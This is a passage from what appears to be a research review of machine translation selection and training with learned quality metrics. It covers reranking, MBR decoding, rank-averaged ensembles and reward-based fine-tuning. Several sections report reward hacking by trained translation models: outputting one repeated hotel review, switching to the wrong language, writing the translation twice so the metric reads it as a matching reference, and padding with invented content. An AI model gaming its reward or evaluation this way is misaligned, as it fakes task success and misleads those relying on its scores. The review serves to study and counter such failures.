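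Metric interference explains part of this, since COMET-QE is closely related to COMET. But BLEURT also scored the COMET-QE selections above beam search in all four tests, and raters disagreed with it each time. BLEU fell sharply for these selections, from 36.0 to 29.8 for the large English–German model. It also fell to 34.3 for tuned reranking, which raters slightly preferred to beam search, so a drop in BLEU is not a reliable warning either.

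Professional MQM annotation of the large models' output confirmed the damage from COMET-QE reranking, which raised critical errors in English–Russian from 49 to 80. Tuned reranking cut major errors in the same language pair from 239 to 141. In English–German, tuned reranking and the two-stage method produced fewer errors of grammatical register, such as the wrong form of "you", but more wrong word choices. In English–Russian, they roughly halved wrong word choices with almost no increase in other errors.

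Six of the seven significant gains came from the small models. This fits the theory that selection helps more when the candidates vary more in quality. However, the small models also translated talks instead of news, and their candidates came from beam search, whereas the large models used nucleus sampling, which draws only from the more probable words. When Fernandes and colleagues sampled without that restriction, selection usually did much worse than the beam-search baseline on automatic metrics, because ranking can't make up for poor candidates.

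### A stronger translator

Kovacs and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with a much stronger translator, the general-purpose language model Gemini 1.0 Pro. They drew 128 samples per sentence and selected one, either by MBR decoding with reference-based metrics or by reranking with QE metrics. Their baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the model's most probable next token at each step.

Selecting translations with xCOMET-XXL as the utility metric raised the average xCOMET-XXL score to 89.9, from 82.3 with greedy decoding. This 7.6-point gain corresponds to 1.9 MQM penalty points on the scale that xCOMET uses for its error spans. Raters gave greedy output an average penalty of only 1.52, so even flawless translations could not have gained that much. The comparison is rough, because the raters saw only a sample of the sentences and xCOMET's full score is not a pure error count.

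The human evaluation by Kovacs and colleagues covered 400 segments in each of six language pairs: English into German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam, and Chinese into English. Raters marked MQM errors, and the same rater scored every version of a given segment, so differences in strictness between raters do not distort the comparison. To limit cost, the evaluation included the COMET-family metrics already described only for English into German and Chinese into English. For the other pairs, it included versions of COMET made for African or Indian languages.

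The published results contain 24 comparisons between greedy decoding and selection by a single metric. The metric's choices had a higher penalty in 18 of them, significantly so in 6, and a lower penalty in the other 6, never significantly. Chance alone would produce about one significant difference in 24 tests, and it could go in either direction. Over all six language pairs, selecting with MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of MetricX, raised the penalty from 1.52 to 1.77, although six other neural metrics scored its choices above greedy output.

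### Which errors increased

The annotations also show which kinds of error changed. Kovacs and colleagues separate errors into accuracy, fluency and a third group for style, terminology and local conventions. Shayegh and colleagues counted style and local conventions as fluency, so the table combines fluency with the third group.

| Chosen by | German: accuracy | German: fluency and other | German: total | Chinese–English: accuracy | Chinese–English: fluency and other | Chinese–English: total |
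| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| greedy decoding | 1.06 | 1.15 | 2.22 | 1.72 | 0.84 | 2.56 |
| MetricX | 1.24 | 1.14 | 2.38 | 2.57 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.42 | 0.90 | 2.32 | 2.54 | 0.51 | 3.05 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 1.62 | 1.12 | 2.74 | 2.44 | 0.60 | 3.04 |
| CometKiwi-XXL | 1.53 | 1.43 | 2.96 | 2.25 | 0.74 | 2.98 |
| COMET-22 | 1.12 | 0.96 | 2.07 | 2.00 | 0.64 | 2.65 |

Accuracy got worse in all ten comparisons with greedy decoding, while other errors decreased in nine. One would expect this pattern if the metrics over-reward surface form. In both language pairs, accuracy fell least with COMET-22, the oldest of the five metrics.

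The trade of accuracy for fluency and style is clearest in Chinese user reviews. Using xCOMET-XXL to choose the English translation lowered the fluency penalty from 0.51 to 0.23 and the penalty for style, terminology and local conventions from 0.54 to 0.36. These improvements total 0.46 points, but the accuracy penalty rose from 1.23 to 2.24, so the overall penalty rose significantly, from 2.28 to 2.83. Since a major error adds 5 points, the rise in the accuracy penalty is equivalent to about one more major error in every five segments.

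In one Chinese source text, a customer phones to ask whether an order has been sent, and the seller replies "not yet" but can ship it in the afternoon. Greedy decoding gave "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon." Selecting by either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL gave a version in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet", which invents a reason for the delay. The rater gave that version an accuracy penalty of 10.

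Kovacs and colleagues present this as a fluent but inaccurate choice, though the rater gave both versions a fluency penalty of 1. Using the human reference, xCOMET-XXL scored the wrong translation 1.000 and the greedy one 0.999. The other versions scored 0.997 or 0.998. xCOMET-XXL barely distinguished these translations at the top of its range, and it ranked the worst one first by a margin of 0.001.

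For English–German user reviews, by contrast, MBR decoding with xCOMET-XXL lowered the total penalty from 3.66 to 3.11. The improvement came from accuracy, where the penalty halved from 2.32 to 1.16. The fluency penalty hardly changed (0.57 to 0.52), and the penalty for other errors nearly doubled (0.77 to 1.44). The drop in the total was not significant, and each type of text accounts for only part of the 400 segments. For German speech transcripts, decoding with the same metric significantly raised the penalty, from 3.59 to 5.43, again mainly because of accuracy. Kovacs and colleagues found no consistent effect of the type of text.

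The lower-resource languages fit the pattern less well. Fluency in the narrow sense got worse in 13 of the 14 comparisons in Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam. When style, terminology and local conventions are counted together with fluency, there are 5 improvements, 7 losses and 2 ties. Selection by metric often reduced accuracy in these languages too, but it did not reliably improve form.

### Why selection no longer helped

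Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier gains from single-metric decoding came mostly from better fluency and style, and that modern language models are already so fluent that only the loss of accuracy remains. In their data, raters scored greedy output above the professional reference translations in every language pair except Chinese–English, whereas earlier studies had found the references better. The fluency penalties also support this. In Chinese–English, greedy output lost only 0.42 points to fluency errors, so removing all of them would not have made up for the 0.72 points that the xCOMET-XXL selections lost in accuracy.

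The earlier experiments support this account only in part. The English–German results of Fernandes and colleagues fit it because register improved while word choice got worse. But their larger gain, in English–Russian, came from better word choice, which is mostly a matter of accuracy. The 2024 study used only one translation model, so it couldn't test whether the same metrics and raters would have found a gain with an older, less fluent model. Each segment also had only one rater, so that rater's oversights remain in the scores.

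A second suggested cause, which can't be the main one, is that MetricX doesn't use the source in MBR decoding and so favours fluent mistranslations that many samples share. Reranking with MetricX-QE and CometKiwi-XXL scores each candidate against the source, and it still raised the accuracy penalty by 0.36 to 0.82 points in the two pairs in the table.

Sampling itself may have caused some of the loss, because a metric that detects the samples' mistakes poorly will select some translations that contain them, even if the mistakes do not raise its scores. As with Amrhein and Sennrich's counts of wrong numbers, ruling this out would require data on randomly chosen samples, and the raters did not score any.

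The choice of metrics probably doesn't explain the difference from the earlier BLEURT result. Kovacs and colleagues compared metric scores with raters' penalties for the same translations. When BLEURT scored these against the 128 samples, its correlations were close to those of MetricX and xCOMET-XXL, and all were low. For xCOMET-XXL, used in the same way, Kendall's tau was 0.275 in Chinese–English but only 0.111 in English–German. With no ties, a tau of 0.111 would mean that the metric orders 56% of pairs correctly. The test is imperfect because some metric had already chosen most of the rated translations, but a decoder has to get these close decisions right.

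### Combining metrics by rank

The most successful remedy in the 2024 study was to choose with several metrics at once. Their raw scores are hard to average because they use different scales, and for MetricX a lower score is better. Kovacs and colleagues therefore averaged ranks:

1. Each metric scores all 128 samples, with reference-based metrics working as in MBR decoding.
2. Each metric's scores become ranks, from 0 for its favourite to 127.
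3. Each sample gets the average of its ranks across the metrics.
4. The system returns the sample with the lowest average.

Four translations of the sentence about the seller show how this works. The ranks below, where 0 is the best rank, come from the scores that Kovacs and colleagues published.

| Wording | MetricX | MetricX-QE | xCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 | Average rank | Rater's penalty |
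| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "not yet" (greedy) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| "don't have it in stock yet" | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 11 |
| "hadn't shipped it" | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 0 |
| "not ready yet" | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

MetricX and xCOMET-XXL rank the translation with the invented reason first, but the other three metrics put it last or joint last. Averaging the ranks selects "not ready yet", in which the rater found no errors. Using ranks also limits each metric's influence, because a score counts only as rank 0 however high it is. In the actual experiment, with 128 samples and more metrics, rank averaging chose another correct version, which had a fluency penalty of 2.

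Over the six language pairs, raters gave greedy decoding an average penalty of 1.52 and the main rank-average ensemble 1.27. This 16% reduction (p < 0.001) is equivalent to about one fewer major error in every 20 segments. The accuracy penalty fell from 0.80 to 0.70, and the penalty for style, terminology and local conventions fell from 0.43 to 0.28. Fluency did not improve. The pool of samples therefore contained better translations than the greedy ones, but selection with a single metric had failed to find them.

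This ensemble used only metrics whose licences allow commercial use, which excluded xCOMET and CometKiwi. According to the paper's text, it was the best system in every pair except English–Hindi, but in the paper's table at least one other ensemble was also slightly ahead in German, Chinese–English and Malayalam. In Chinese–English, the gain over greedy decoding was small (2.56 to 2.49), and accuracy was slightly worse.

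A version that needs less computation first used QE metrics to reduce the 128 samples to 32, then applied MBR decoding to those. It also reached an average of 1.27. For each reference-based metric, it needs 32² = 1,024 comparisons per sentence instead of 128² = 16,384.

Kovacs and colleagues think that ensembles help because each metric gives high scores to different bad translations. In the normal-distribution model from the theory section, choosing from 128 candidates using one metric with error variance 1 raised quality by 1.83. Averaging four such metrics with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.25 and raises the gain to 2.32. If the errors of each pair of metrics correlate at 0.5, the variance falls only to 0.625 and the gain is 2.03.

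One result of the human evaluation fits this explanation well. Filtering with MetricX-QE and then applying MBR decoding with MetricX gave a penalty of 1.53, no better than greedy decoding. The two metrics are closely related, so they probably share many errors. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the successful ensembles also contained more metrics.

### Larger pools of candidates

Tan, Mitani and colleagues reported much better results from a single metric in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025). They used the 2022 CometKiwi to choose among up to 1,024 translations from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Four bilingual annotators rated 50 segments of English–Japanese output for each model size on the 0–100 ESA scale.

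| Model size (parameters) | One sample | Best of 1,024 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 45.7 | 62.2 | 16.5 |
| 7 billion | 44.7 | 67.4 | 22.8 |
| 14 billion | 60.2 | 69.8 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 67.1 | 73.0 | 5.9 |
| 72 billion | 69.4 | 74.6 | 5.2 |

The largest model's selected translations scored slightly above the human references, which scored 73.5. With 1,024 candidates, each of the four smaller models also scored above a single sample from the next larger one. BLEU and a related string metric had ranked each of these pairs the other way round. However, the averages cover only 50 segments, and the 7-billion-parameter model's single samples scored below those of the 3-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the averages are noisy.

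These gains are consistent with the 2024 results because the baselines differ. Tan and colleagues compared the selected translation with one random sample, while Kovacs and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding, which can be much better than a random sample. The Qwen experiment shows that CometKiwi selects translations well above the pool's average, but not that they are better than greedy output. The gains are smaller for stronger models, as expected if those models' samples differ less in quality.

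The same procedure failed in English–Icelandic, a language pair with less training data. The neural metrics rose steadily with the number of candidates, but the string metrics fell for every model except the largest. Tan and colleagues found that the selected outputs often switched into other languages, such as Chinese. For one sentence about oversight of jails, they list the winner at several pool sizes:

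| Candidates | CometKiwi score of the winner | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.298 | garbled Icelandic |
| 64 | 0.361 | garbled Icelandic |
| 256 | 0.414 | garbled Icelandic with a passage of Chinese |
| 1,024 | 0.804 | almost entirely Chinese |

The Chinese text conveys much of the source's meaning, so CometKiwi correctly detected a better match in content, but it gave too little weight to the target language. Zouhar and colleagues had found the same weakness by swapping in translations from the wrong language. Here it appeared during decoding, without anyone looking for it. The chosen output was more faithful to the source than its garbled competitors, so the failure is not a preference for fluent but inaccurate text.

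A larger pool is more likely to contain an output that the metric overrates. If one sample in 500 is in the wrong language and always gets the top score, the chance that such a sample wins is 1.6% with 8 candidates, 23% with 128 and 87% with 1,024. QUIT, a method from *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026), determines separately for each sentence when to stop generating candidates. It is meant to save computation, but stopping early would also make the pool less likely to include a rare output that the metric overrates.

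### Newer selection methods

*When is more search useful?* (2026) assumes that reranking and MBR decoding produce translations closer to human preferences than a search for the most probable output does. The early experiments support this assumption, but the human ratings of Gemini's output do not support it when a single metric selects the translation. It is also unclear whether MBR decoding is worth the extra computation. *Quality Estimation Reranking for Document-Level Translation* (2025) uses reranking partly because earlier studies had found no definite advantage for MBR decoding, and it reports improvements with several QE metrics and translation models.

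Other researchers have changed how MBR decoding combines its scores. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, start from the fact that many metrics are asymmetric, so translation A scored against B may get a different result from B scored against A. Ordinary MBR decoding uses only one direction. Their version also scores the sampled reference r against the candidate h, and it turns scores into shares:

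P(h | r) = u(h, r) / Σ u(h′, r), summed over all candidates h′

Each reference thus has one vote, split among the candidates. A separate weight controls how much more a reference counts if it gives every candidate a high score, and other weights control the reverse direction and the candidates' own totals. Ordinary MBR decoding is one setting of these weights.

Sakai and colleagues tested nine values of each of the four weights on 12 translation tasks, with 256 candidates from a small multilingual model. Giving more weight to the reverse direction lowered the results for BLEU and chrF. It also lowered the results for COMET once the weight exceeded a small amount, but it improved them for BERTScore, which compares the encoder's vectors for individual tokens. They evaluated the output with the same four metrics that they used for selection, which they considered reasonably reliable proxies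 for human judgement. The experiment shows how to get higher metric scores from a fixed pool of candidates, but it is subject to the same metric interference that inflated xCOMET-XXL's scores for its own selections.

*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026), which describes the University of Amsterdam's entry, reports that its "contrastive reranking" correlates much better with human judgements than more standard methods of selecting by metric. A higher correlation should lead to better choices, but showing a gain in quality would also require raters to prefer the chosen translations to the model's greedy output.

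## Training experiments: using the metric as a reward

Unlike reranking or MBR decoding, training on a metric can make an output that the metric overrates more common from one training round to the next. Results range from slightly better translations to a model that returned a German hotel review for more than a third of its inputs.

### A mild case with BLEURT

Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, wanted to know whether training on BLEURT improves translations or teaches a model to fool the metric with meaningless text. They fine-tuned models that translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each source sentence, the model produced ten candidates by beam search, and BLEURT scored each one against the human reference. The training loss used only the best-scoring candidate y⁺ and the worst-scoring one y⁻:

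loss = max(0, m − s(y⁺) + s(y⁻))

Here s is the translation model's own score for a candidate. The loss is zero when the model scores y⁺ above y⁻ by at least the margin m, so that pair stops changing the model. An older version of this loss pushed down the candidate the model scored highest instead of the worst candidate. That made training unstable, because the highest-scoring candidate was sometimes a good translation.

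| Translation into English from | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEU before | BLEU after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 0.167 | 0.195 | 30.2 | 28.9 |
| Romanian | 0.069 | 0.077 | 34.1 | 34.2 |
| Russian | 0.086 | 0.155 | 34.2 | 33.1 |
| Japanese | 0.154 | 0.202 | 28.8 | 20.8 |

BLEURT rose for all four languages, though by no more than about a seventh of its standard deviation across ordinary translations. BLEU fell for three of them, including Japanese, where it fell by more than a quarter.

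Crowd workers then compared the tuned models with the originals for German, Russian and Japanese. They saw the human reference and separately judged meaning, fluency and coverage (whether anything was missing). Across the three languages, they preferred the BLEURT-trained model's coverage in 23% of comparisons and the original's in 17%, with ties in the rest. They preferred the BLEURT-trained model for meaning in 24% and the original in 22%, and for fluency they preferred each in 21%.

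The sample is too small to support Shu and colleagues' reading of this as a clear sign of better coverage. With 50 sentences per language, 23% against 17% is roughly 35 wins against 26, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. A model they trained on a smoothed version of BLEU also did at least as well against the original, with 26% to 16% on meaning and 22% to 16% on coverage.

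The ratings do support the more limited conclusion that disagreement between a neural metric and a string metric is a reason to look at the translations but doesn't prove reward hacking. For Japanese, BLEU fell by eight points, yet the workers saw little difference between the two models (26% to 29% on meaning, 24% to 22% on fluency and 22% to 20% on coverage). The researchers also read 40 translations for which BLEURT had risen sharply while smoothed BLEU had fallen. They judged 25 of them better than the original model's version and only 5 worse. In one, "modern scientific breakthroughs" became "the latest scientific breakthroughs", which is closer to the "recent" achievements of the reference but gains nothing in BLEU.

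### One hotel review for unrelated inputs

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used training as a way to expose weaknesses in metrics. Their method, minimum risk training, lowers the expected loss over a set of candidates:

risk = Σ P(y | x) × Δ(y, y*), summed over the candidates y

P is the model's probability for a candidate, y* is the human reference, and Δ is a loss that falls as the metric score rises. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and losses of 0.3 and 0.1, the risk is 0.22. The model can lower it towards 0.1 by moving probability to the second candidate. Unlike the margin loss above, this loss keeps training the model as long as a better-scoring candidate exists.

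The team first trained ordinary translation models in six directions, then fine-tuned each on one metric at a time. For English–German, the scores had changed as follows by the time the optimised metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score dropped below zero.

| Change in | Trained on BLEURT | Trained on COMET |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEURT | +15% | +2% |
| COMET | −435% | +13% |
| UniTE (reference only) | −423% | +11% |
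| BERTScore | −107% | −3% |
| BLEU | −100% | −15% |

The BLEURT-trained model had stopped translating. Its most frequent output praised a hotel's location and helpful staff, then repeated this in slightly different words. That text and a variant that differed by one capital letter made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test set outputs, and many of the rest were similar. BLEURT gave the text 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". BLEURT can detect a mistranslation only by comparing the output with the reference, but the reference had almost no effect on this text's score.

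Yan and colleagues propose two causes that work together. The English–German training corpus contains many near-identical hotel reviews, so the translation model can easily produce such sentences whatever the source. BLEURT failed to penalise them, possibly because its developers had also trained it on artificial examples derived from translation corpora. The researchers found the reviews in the corpus but didn't retrain the model without them, so the explanation remains untested.

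BARTScore, which scores a text by the probability a language model assigns to it, failed differently. Training on it for German–English produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!". In this case the researchers suspect the metric's design, since such a score tends to be higher for text that is easy to generate.

COMET did much better in this experiment. BLEU fell by 15%, but Shu and colleagues' Japanese result shows that human judgements can stay almost unchanged when BLEU falls further. The rise in UniTE is weak evidence of improvement because UniTE uses the same XLM-RoBERTa encoder as COMET, and the researchers found that metrics built on the same model tend to rise and fall together. BLEURT, which has a different encoder, rose by only 2%.

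The two columns also reflect different amounts of training. The COMET score peaked after 550 steps and the BLEURT score after 5,750, so the COMET-trained model had far fewer updates in which to drift. Training on BLEURT caused no collapse when the output language was English. In those directions, the BLEURT score peaked after 100 to 550 steps, and the COMET and UniTE scores rose with it. That agrees with the results of Shu and colleagues, who translated only into English. No people rated these outputs, so the experiment can't establish whether the COMET-trained models translated better than before.

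Two changes prevented the collapse in English–German. One was to mix minimum risk training with the usual training loss, which rewards the model for predicting each token of the human reference. With 40% to 60% of the weight on the usual loss, the learned metrics rose and the string metrics stayed level. The other was to train on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET, which both give the hotel review a very low score, so the combined reward no longer favours it.

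The researchers checked for repetition by computing the entropy of the outputs, which is highest when no two are alike. The entropy was 6.58 bits for the BLEURT-only model and 11.55 bits for both combinations, the maximum for 3,003 sentences. The researchers acknowledge that comparing metrics in this way can't reveal a weakness that all the metrics share.

### Training without references

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used a QE metric as the reward, which needs no human references, so the model could train on untranslated text. In each round of the training method, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), the model samples eight translations for each of 1,024 source sentences. It then trains on the translation with the highest QE score for each sentence, as if it were a human translation. The next round samples from the updated model.

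They tried three QE metrics as rewards with two starting models: LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model, and NLLB-200-1.3B, a multilingual translation model. They trained each model separately on well-resourced directions (English to and from German and Chinese) and on directions with less data (Ukrainian to and from English and Czech), making four settings per metric. With COMET-QE-DA, a reference-free member of the COMET family, BLEURT scores eventually fell in three of the four settings while the reward kept rising. In two of those three, BLEURT scores rose before they fell, much like the curves that Gao and colleagues measured for chatbot reward models.

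In one Chinese–English example, COMET-QE-DA, the metric used as the reward, scored the correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", at 2.84. A version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60, and a version mostly in German scored 4.58.

Such errors stayed rare through the middle of training and then surged. Repeated selection can produce this pattern. Suppose one output in 1,000 is in the wrong language and always gets the highest score. With eight samples per sentence, such an output wins for 0.8% of sentences. If training on the winners raises the model's rate of wrong-language outputs to 0.8%, they win for 6.2% of sentences in the second round, 40% in the third and 98% in the fourth. Real updates are smaller and the growth is slower, but a developer who checked a few outputs halfway through could still find nothing wrong.

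The worst results came from NLLB on the less-resourced directions. The table gives COMET-22 and BLEURT scores, both computed with human references, before feedback training, after RAFT, and after the repaired version described below.

| Direction | Before (COMET / BLEURT) | RAFT | RAFT+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 / 70.2 | 85.2 / 72.5 | 84.5 / 71.3 |
| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 / 62.7 | 64.7 / 33.2 | 77.7 / 67.0 |
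| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 / 61.5 | 70.5 / 29.7 | 83.1 / 70.3 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 / 43.4 | 73.8 / 30.1 | 72.0 / 55.1 |
| average | 71.2 / 59.4 | 73.6 / 41.4 | 79.3 / 65.9 |

On average, COMET rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18.0. He and colleagues read the outputs and found that many were in the wrong language. The clearest case of metric interference is Czech–Ukrainian, where COMET scored the collapsed model higher than the repaired one, although BLEURT rated it 25 points lower and the string metric chrF gave it 10.3, compared with 43.3 for the repaired model. The COMET model used for evaluation had the same flaw as the related reference-free model, even though it compared outputs with a human reference.

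The collapse occurred with more than one reward. BLEURT fell by 7.5 points when the reward was a version of the metric fine-tuned on MQM ratings, and by 19.2 points when it was UniTE. The collapse wasn't limited to RAFT either, as minimum risk training also raised the same kind of reward while quality fell. The starting model mattered more, since LLaMA gained 11 BLEURT points when trained on the same less-resourced directions with plain RAFT and COMET-QE-DA.

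### Penalties for errors that a program can detect

He and colleagues repaired the reward, in a version they call RAFT+, by subtracting a penalty P for errors that a simple program can recognise:

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y) − P, if the length ratio |y|/|x| is outside [L, U] or y is in the wrong language

r⁺(x, y) = r(x, y), otherwise

They set P to infinity, which works because RAFT uses the scores only to pick the best candidate. The limits L and U cover the most common half of the length ratios in the training data, so about half of ordinary human translations would fail the length test. Such a strict rule does little harm because one acceptable candidate out of eight is enough.

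With this rule, BLEURT rose steadily during training in all four settings with COMET-QE-DA. The reward rose more slowly than before, and in one setting it fell. On the NLLB directions in the table, the 18-point loss became a gain of more than 6 points. But with UniTE as the reward on the well-resourced directions, NLLB still lost 0.7 BLEURT points while COMET rose by 0.6. He and colleagues suspect the cause is errors that involve neither length nor language. Their rule also depends on automatic language identification, which is unreliable for languages with very little data.

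Professional translators compared the LLaMA model's translations of English and Chinese test sentences before and after RAFT+ training. They judged the trained model's translation better or equal in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. These results rule out widespread damage, but they include ties, so they don't show how large the improvement was. The translators did not rate plain RAFT, and they judged overall quality rather than accuracy and fluency separately.

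Two years later, Liu and colleagues found the same kinds of failure with newer metrics and with GRPO, which scores each sampled translation against the average of its group. They trained LLaMAX, a language model for about 100 languages, with MetricX-24 as the only reward. The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.7% to 92.4%. In one example, the model paraphrased an English sentence in English instead of translating it into Chinese, and MetricX gave the output a penalty of only 0.66, less than the penalty for one minor error.

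One failure arose because MetricX and xCOMET read the source, the translation and any reference as one joined sequence. If the model writes its translation twice, the metric can treat the second copy as a human reference that matches the first exactly. A model with half a billion parameters came to do this in every output, but the larger models didn't.

To counter these failures, the team built a combined reward called WALAR:

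r(x, y) = −25, if y is in the wrong language

r(x, y) = MetricX(x, y) + 20 × F1(x, y), otherwise

MetricX here runs from −25 to 0. F1 measures how well the words of the source and the translation match. A separate multilingual model turns each word into a vector, and a program pairs source and translation words whose vectors are similar in both directions. Precision (P) is the share of translation words that are paired, recall (R) is the share of source words that are paired, and F1 is 2PR/(P + R).

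Suppose a source sentence and its translation have 20 words each, and 18 of them pair up. Precision and recall are both 0.9, so F1 is also 0.9 and adds 18 points to the reward. If the model appends 10 invented words, precision drops to 0.6, F1 to 0.72 and the bonus to 14.4. The padding lowers the bonus by 3.6 points, which is more than the penalty for three minor errors on the MetricX scale.

This word-matching score treats a word copied from the source as a perfect match, so models trained on it could start mixing source words into their translations. The language identifier often missed this, so Liu and colleagues added a second program that finds passages in another language and removes them before scoring. A wrong year would probably still go unpenalized, since "1980" is likely to be the closest match for "1970" in the sentence. If so, word matching does little to fix the weak penalties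 for wrong numbers that Amrhein and Sennrich found in COMET.

Removing parts of the reward shows what each part does. The BLEU and xCOMET columns below cover translation into a set of major languages. BLEU here uses one tokeniser for all languages. xCOMET uses the human reference, and output in the wrong language gets the lowest possible xCOMET score.

| Reward | Wrong language | Mean length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
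| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none (starting model) | 7.7% | 83.0 | 18.8 | 69.5 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40.0 | 3.3 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79.1 | 13.7 | 73.0 |
| full WALAR reward | 4.4% | 65.2 | 20.9 | 72.4 |
| human references | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

The language check removed the collapse. Without word matching in the reward, however, BLEU was five points below the starting model's score, even though xCOMET was higher than with the full reward. Liu and colleagues attribute the low BLEU to added content. The mean output length only partly supports this explanation, because the starting model's outputs were even longer.

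On validation data, raising the weight of the word-matching term from 0 to 20 similarly increased BLEU from 12.9 to 19.7, while xCOMET fell from 73.6 to 72.5 and the MetricX penalty rose from 4.4 to 5.3. The researchers chose the weight with the best BLEU score because they expected training to inflate the neural metrics. That is reasonable, but freer wording would also have lowered BLEU, and no one rated these intermediate models.

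Native speakers compared the fully trained LLaMAX model with the original in two language pairs. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the trained model in 42% of cases, called 34% ties, and preferred the original in the remaining 24%. For English–Kannada, they preferred the trained model in 51% of cases and the original in 10%, with 39% ties. The average score from Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model that scored the translations against human references, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100 across more than 1,400 translation directions. These are the best results for metric-based training in this group of experiments, and they come from languages in which the starting model was weak.

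### Training on preferred and rejected translations

Preference optimisation trains on pairs of translations that the metric has already ranked. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024), in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, studied a variant called contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which minimises

−log σ( β log [πθ(y⁺|x) / πθ(y⁻|x)] ) − log πθ(y⁺|x)

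The first term widens the gap between the preferred translation y⁺ and the rejected one y⁻. It resembles direct preference optimisation but drops the comparison with the starting model. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on y⁺, which raises the probability of y⁺ itself. A model trained with the second term alone provides a clean comparison, because it is trained on the same preferred texts without being pushed away from the rejected ones.

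The starting model was ALMA-13B, a language model adapted for translation. Each source sentence had three candidate translations: one from ALMA, one from GPT-4 and a human reference. Reference-free xCOMET scores determined the best and worst of the three. The scores below are for translation out of English.

| Training | xCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 91.9 | 81.2 | 49.5 |
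| fine-tuning on the preferred translation | 92.4 | 81.7 | 50.3 |
| CPO | 92.8 | 83.6 | 47.7 |
| CPO, no human references among the candidates | 92.4 | 82.0 | 50.7 |
| CPO, human reference always preferred | 87.0 | 80.0 | 39.8 |

CPO raised both COMET-family metrics and lowered chrF, which looks like an early stage of reward hacking. When the researchers left human references out of the candidates but still used the same metric to choose the preferred translations, chrF no longer fell and most of the gain in CometKiwi disappeared. The fall in chrF therefore depended on the candidates as well as the metric, and it may not mean the translations got worse.

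The last row can't show reward hacking, because the optimised metric fell along with the others. Fine-tuning on the same human references without the first term raised xCOMET to 92.4, so the harm came from pushing the model away from the rejected translations. When scores fall after preference training, the cause may be the training method rather than a flaw in the metric.

When chrF was used to rank the candidates, the human reference always ranked first because it matches itself exactly. Yet CPO lowered chrF from 49.5 to 42.5 for translation out of English and from 58.5 to 45.3 for translation into English. Removing the references from the candidate pool reversed both losses.

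Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also built pairs from 50 samples of ALMA's own translations. They report that this worked about as well as using several systems and kept the different metrics in better agreement. Training on a model's own samples led to collapse under RAFT but not here. One likely reason is that these experiments made a single pass over a fixed set of pairs, so a strange output that won once could not become more common in a later round.

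Plain fine-tuning also gave more balanced gains than reinforcement learning in the WALAR experiments. Fine-tuning LLaMAX on the best of 32 samples per sentence produced 70% of the BLEU gain that reinforcement learning achieved with the same reward, but only 36% of the xCOMET gain. Optimizing the reward harder therefore improved related neural metrics much more than string overlap. BLEU misses some real improvements and xCOMET may overstate others, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the extra gain readers would notice.

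### What human raters saw

People rated the output of trained models in three of these five groups of experiments:

| Study | Reward | Raters compared | Separate ratings of accuracy and fluency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shu and colleagues | BLEURT | tuned and original model | yes |
| He and colleagues | QE metric with penalties | RAFT+ and original model | no |
| Liu and colleagues | MetricX, word matching, language check | WALAR and original model | no |

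None of the raters saw output from a collapsed model. The evidence for the gross failures comes from researchers who read outputs, from language identification and from string metrics. That evidence is enough to show that the wrong-language output and the hotel review, which was unrelated to the source sentence, were not valid translations. Since the rewards had risen, these are firm cases of reward hacking.

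These cases are poor evidence that learned metrics over-reward fluent surface form. The hotel review repeats itself and contains "hilfehilfsbereit", which is not a German word. Output in the wrong language can still convey the source's meaning, as in Tan and colleagues' Icelandic test. In each case, the metric gave too little weight to the required language or, with BLEURT, to the reference.

Padding fits the claim better, because the added text is fluent and unsupported by the source. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the source says only that a doctor discovered a drug-resistant form of tuberculosis in a region of South Africa. A Spanish output added a sentence on which treatments fail and which drugs patients need. MetricX gave this output a penalty of 3.11, though a single major addition carries a penalty of 5 under MQM.

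These training experiments provide no comparable evidence of a subtler trade of accuracy for fluency, like the one Kovacs and colleagues' annotators found in translations selected by a metric. Only Shu and colleagues report separate ratings for fluency and coverage, which show no gain in fluency and a small, uncertain gain in coverage. Their model was lightly optimised, and for BLEURT rather than a COMET-family metric. The other two evaluations measured overall preference, which could hide such a trade if smoother wording made up for an occasional error of meaning.

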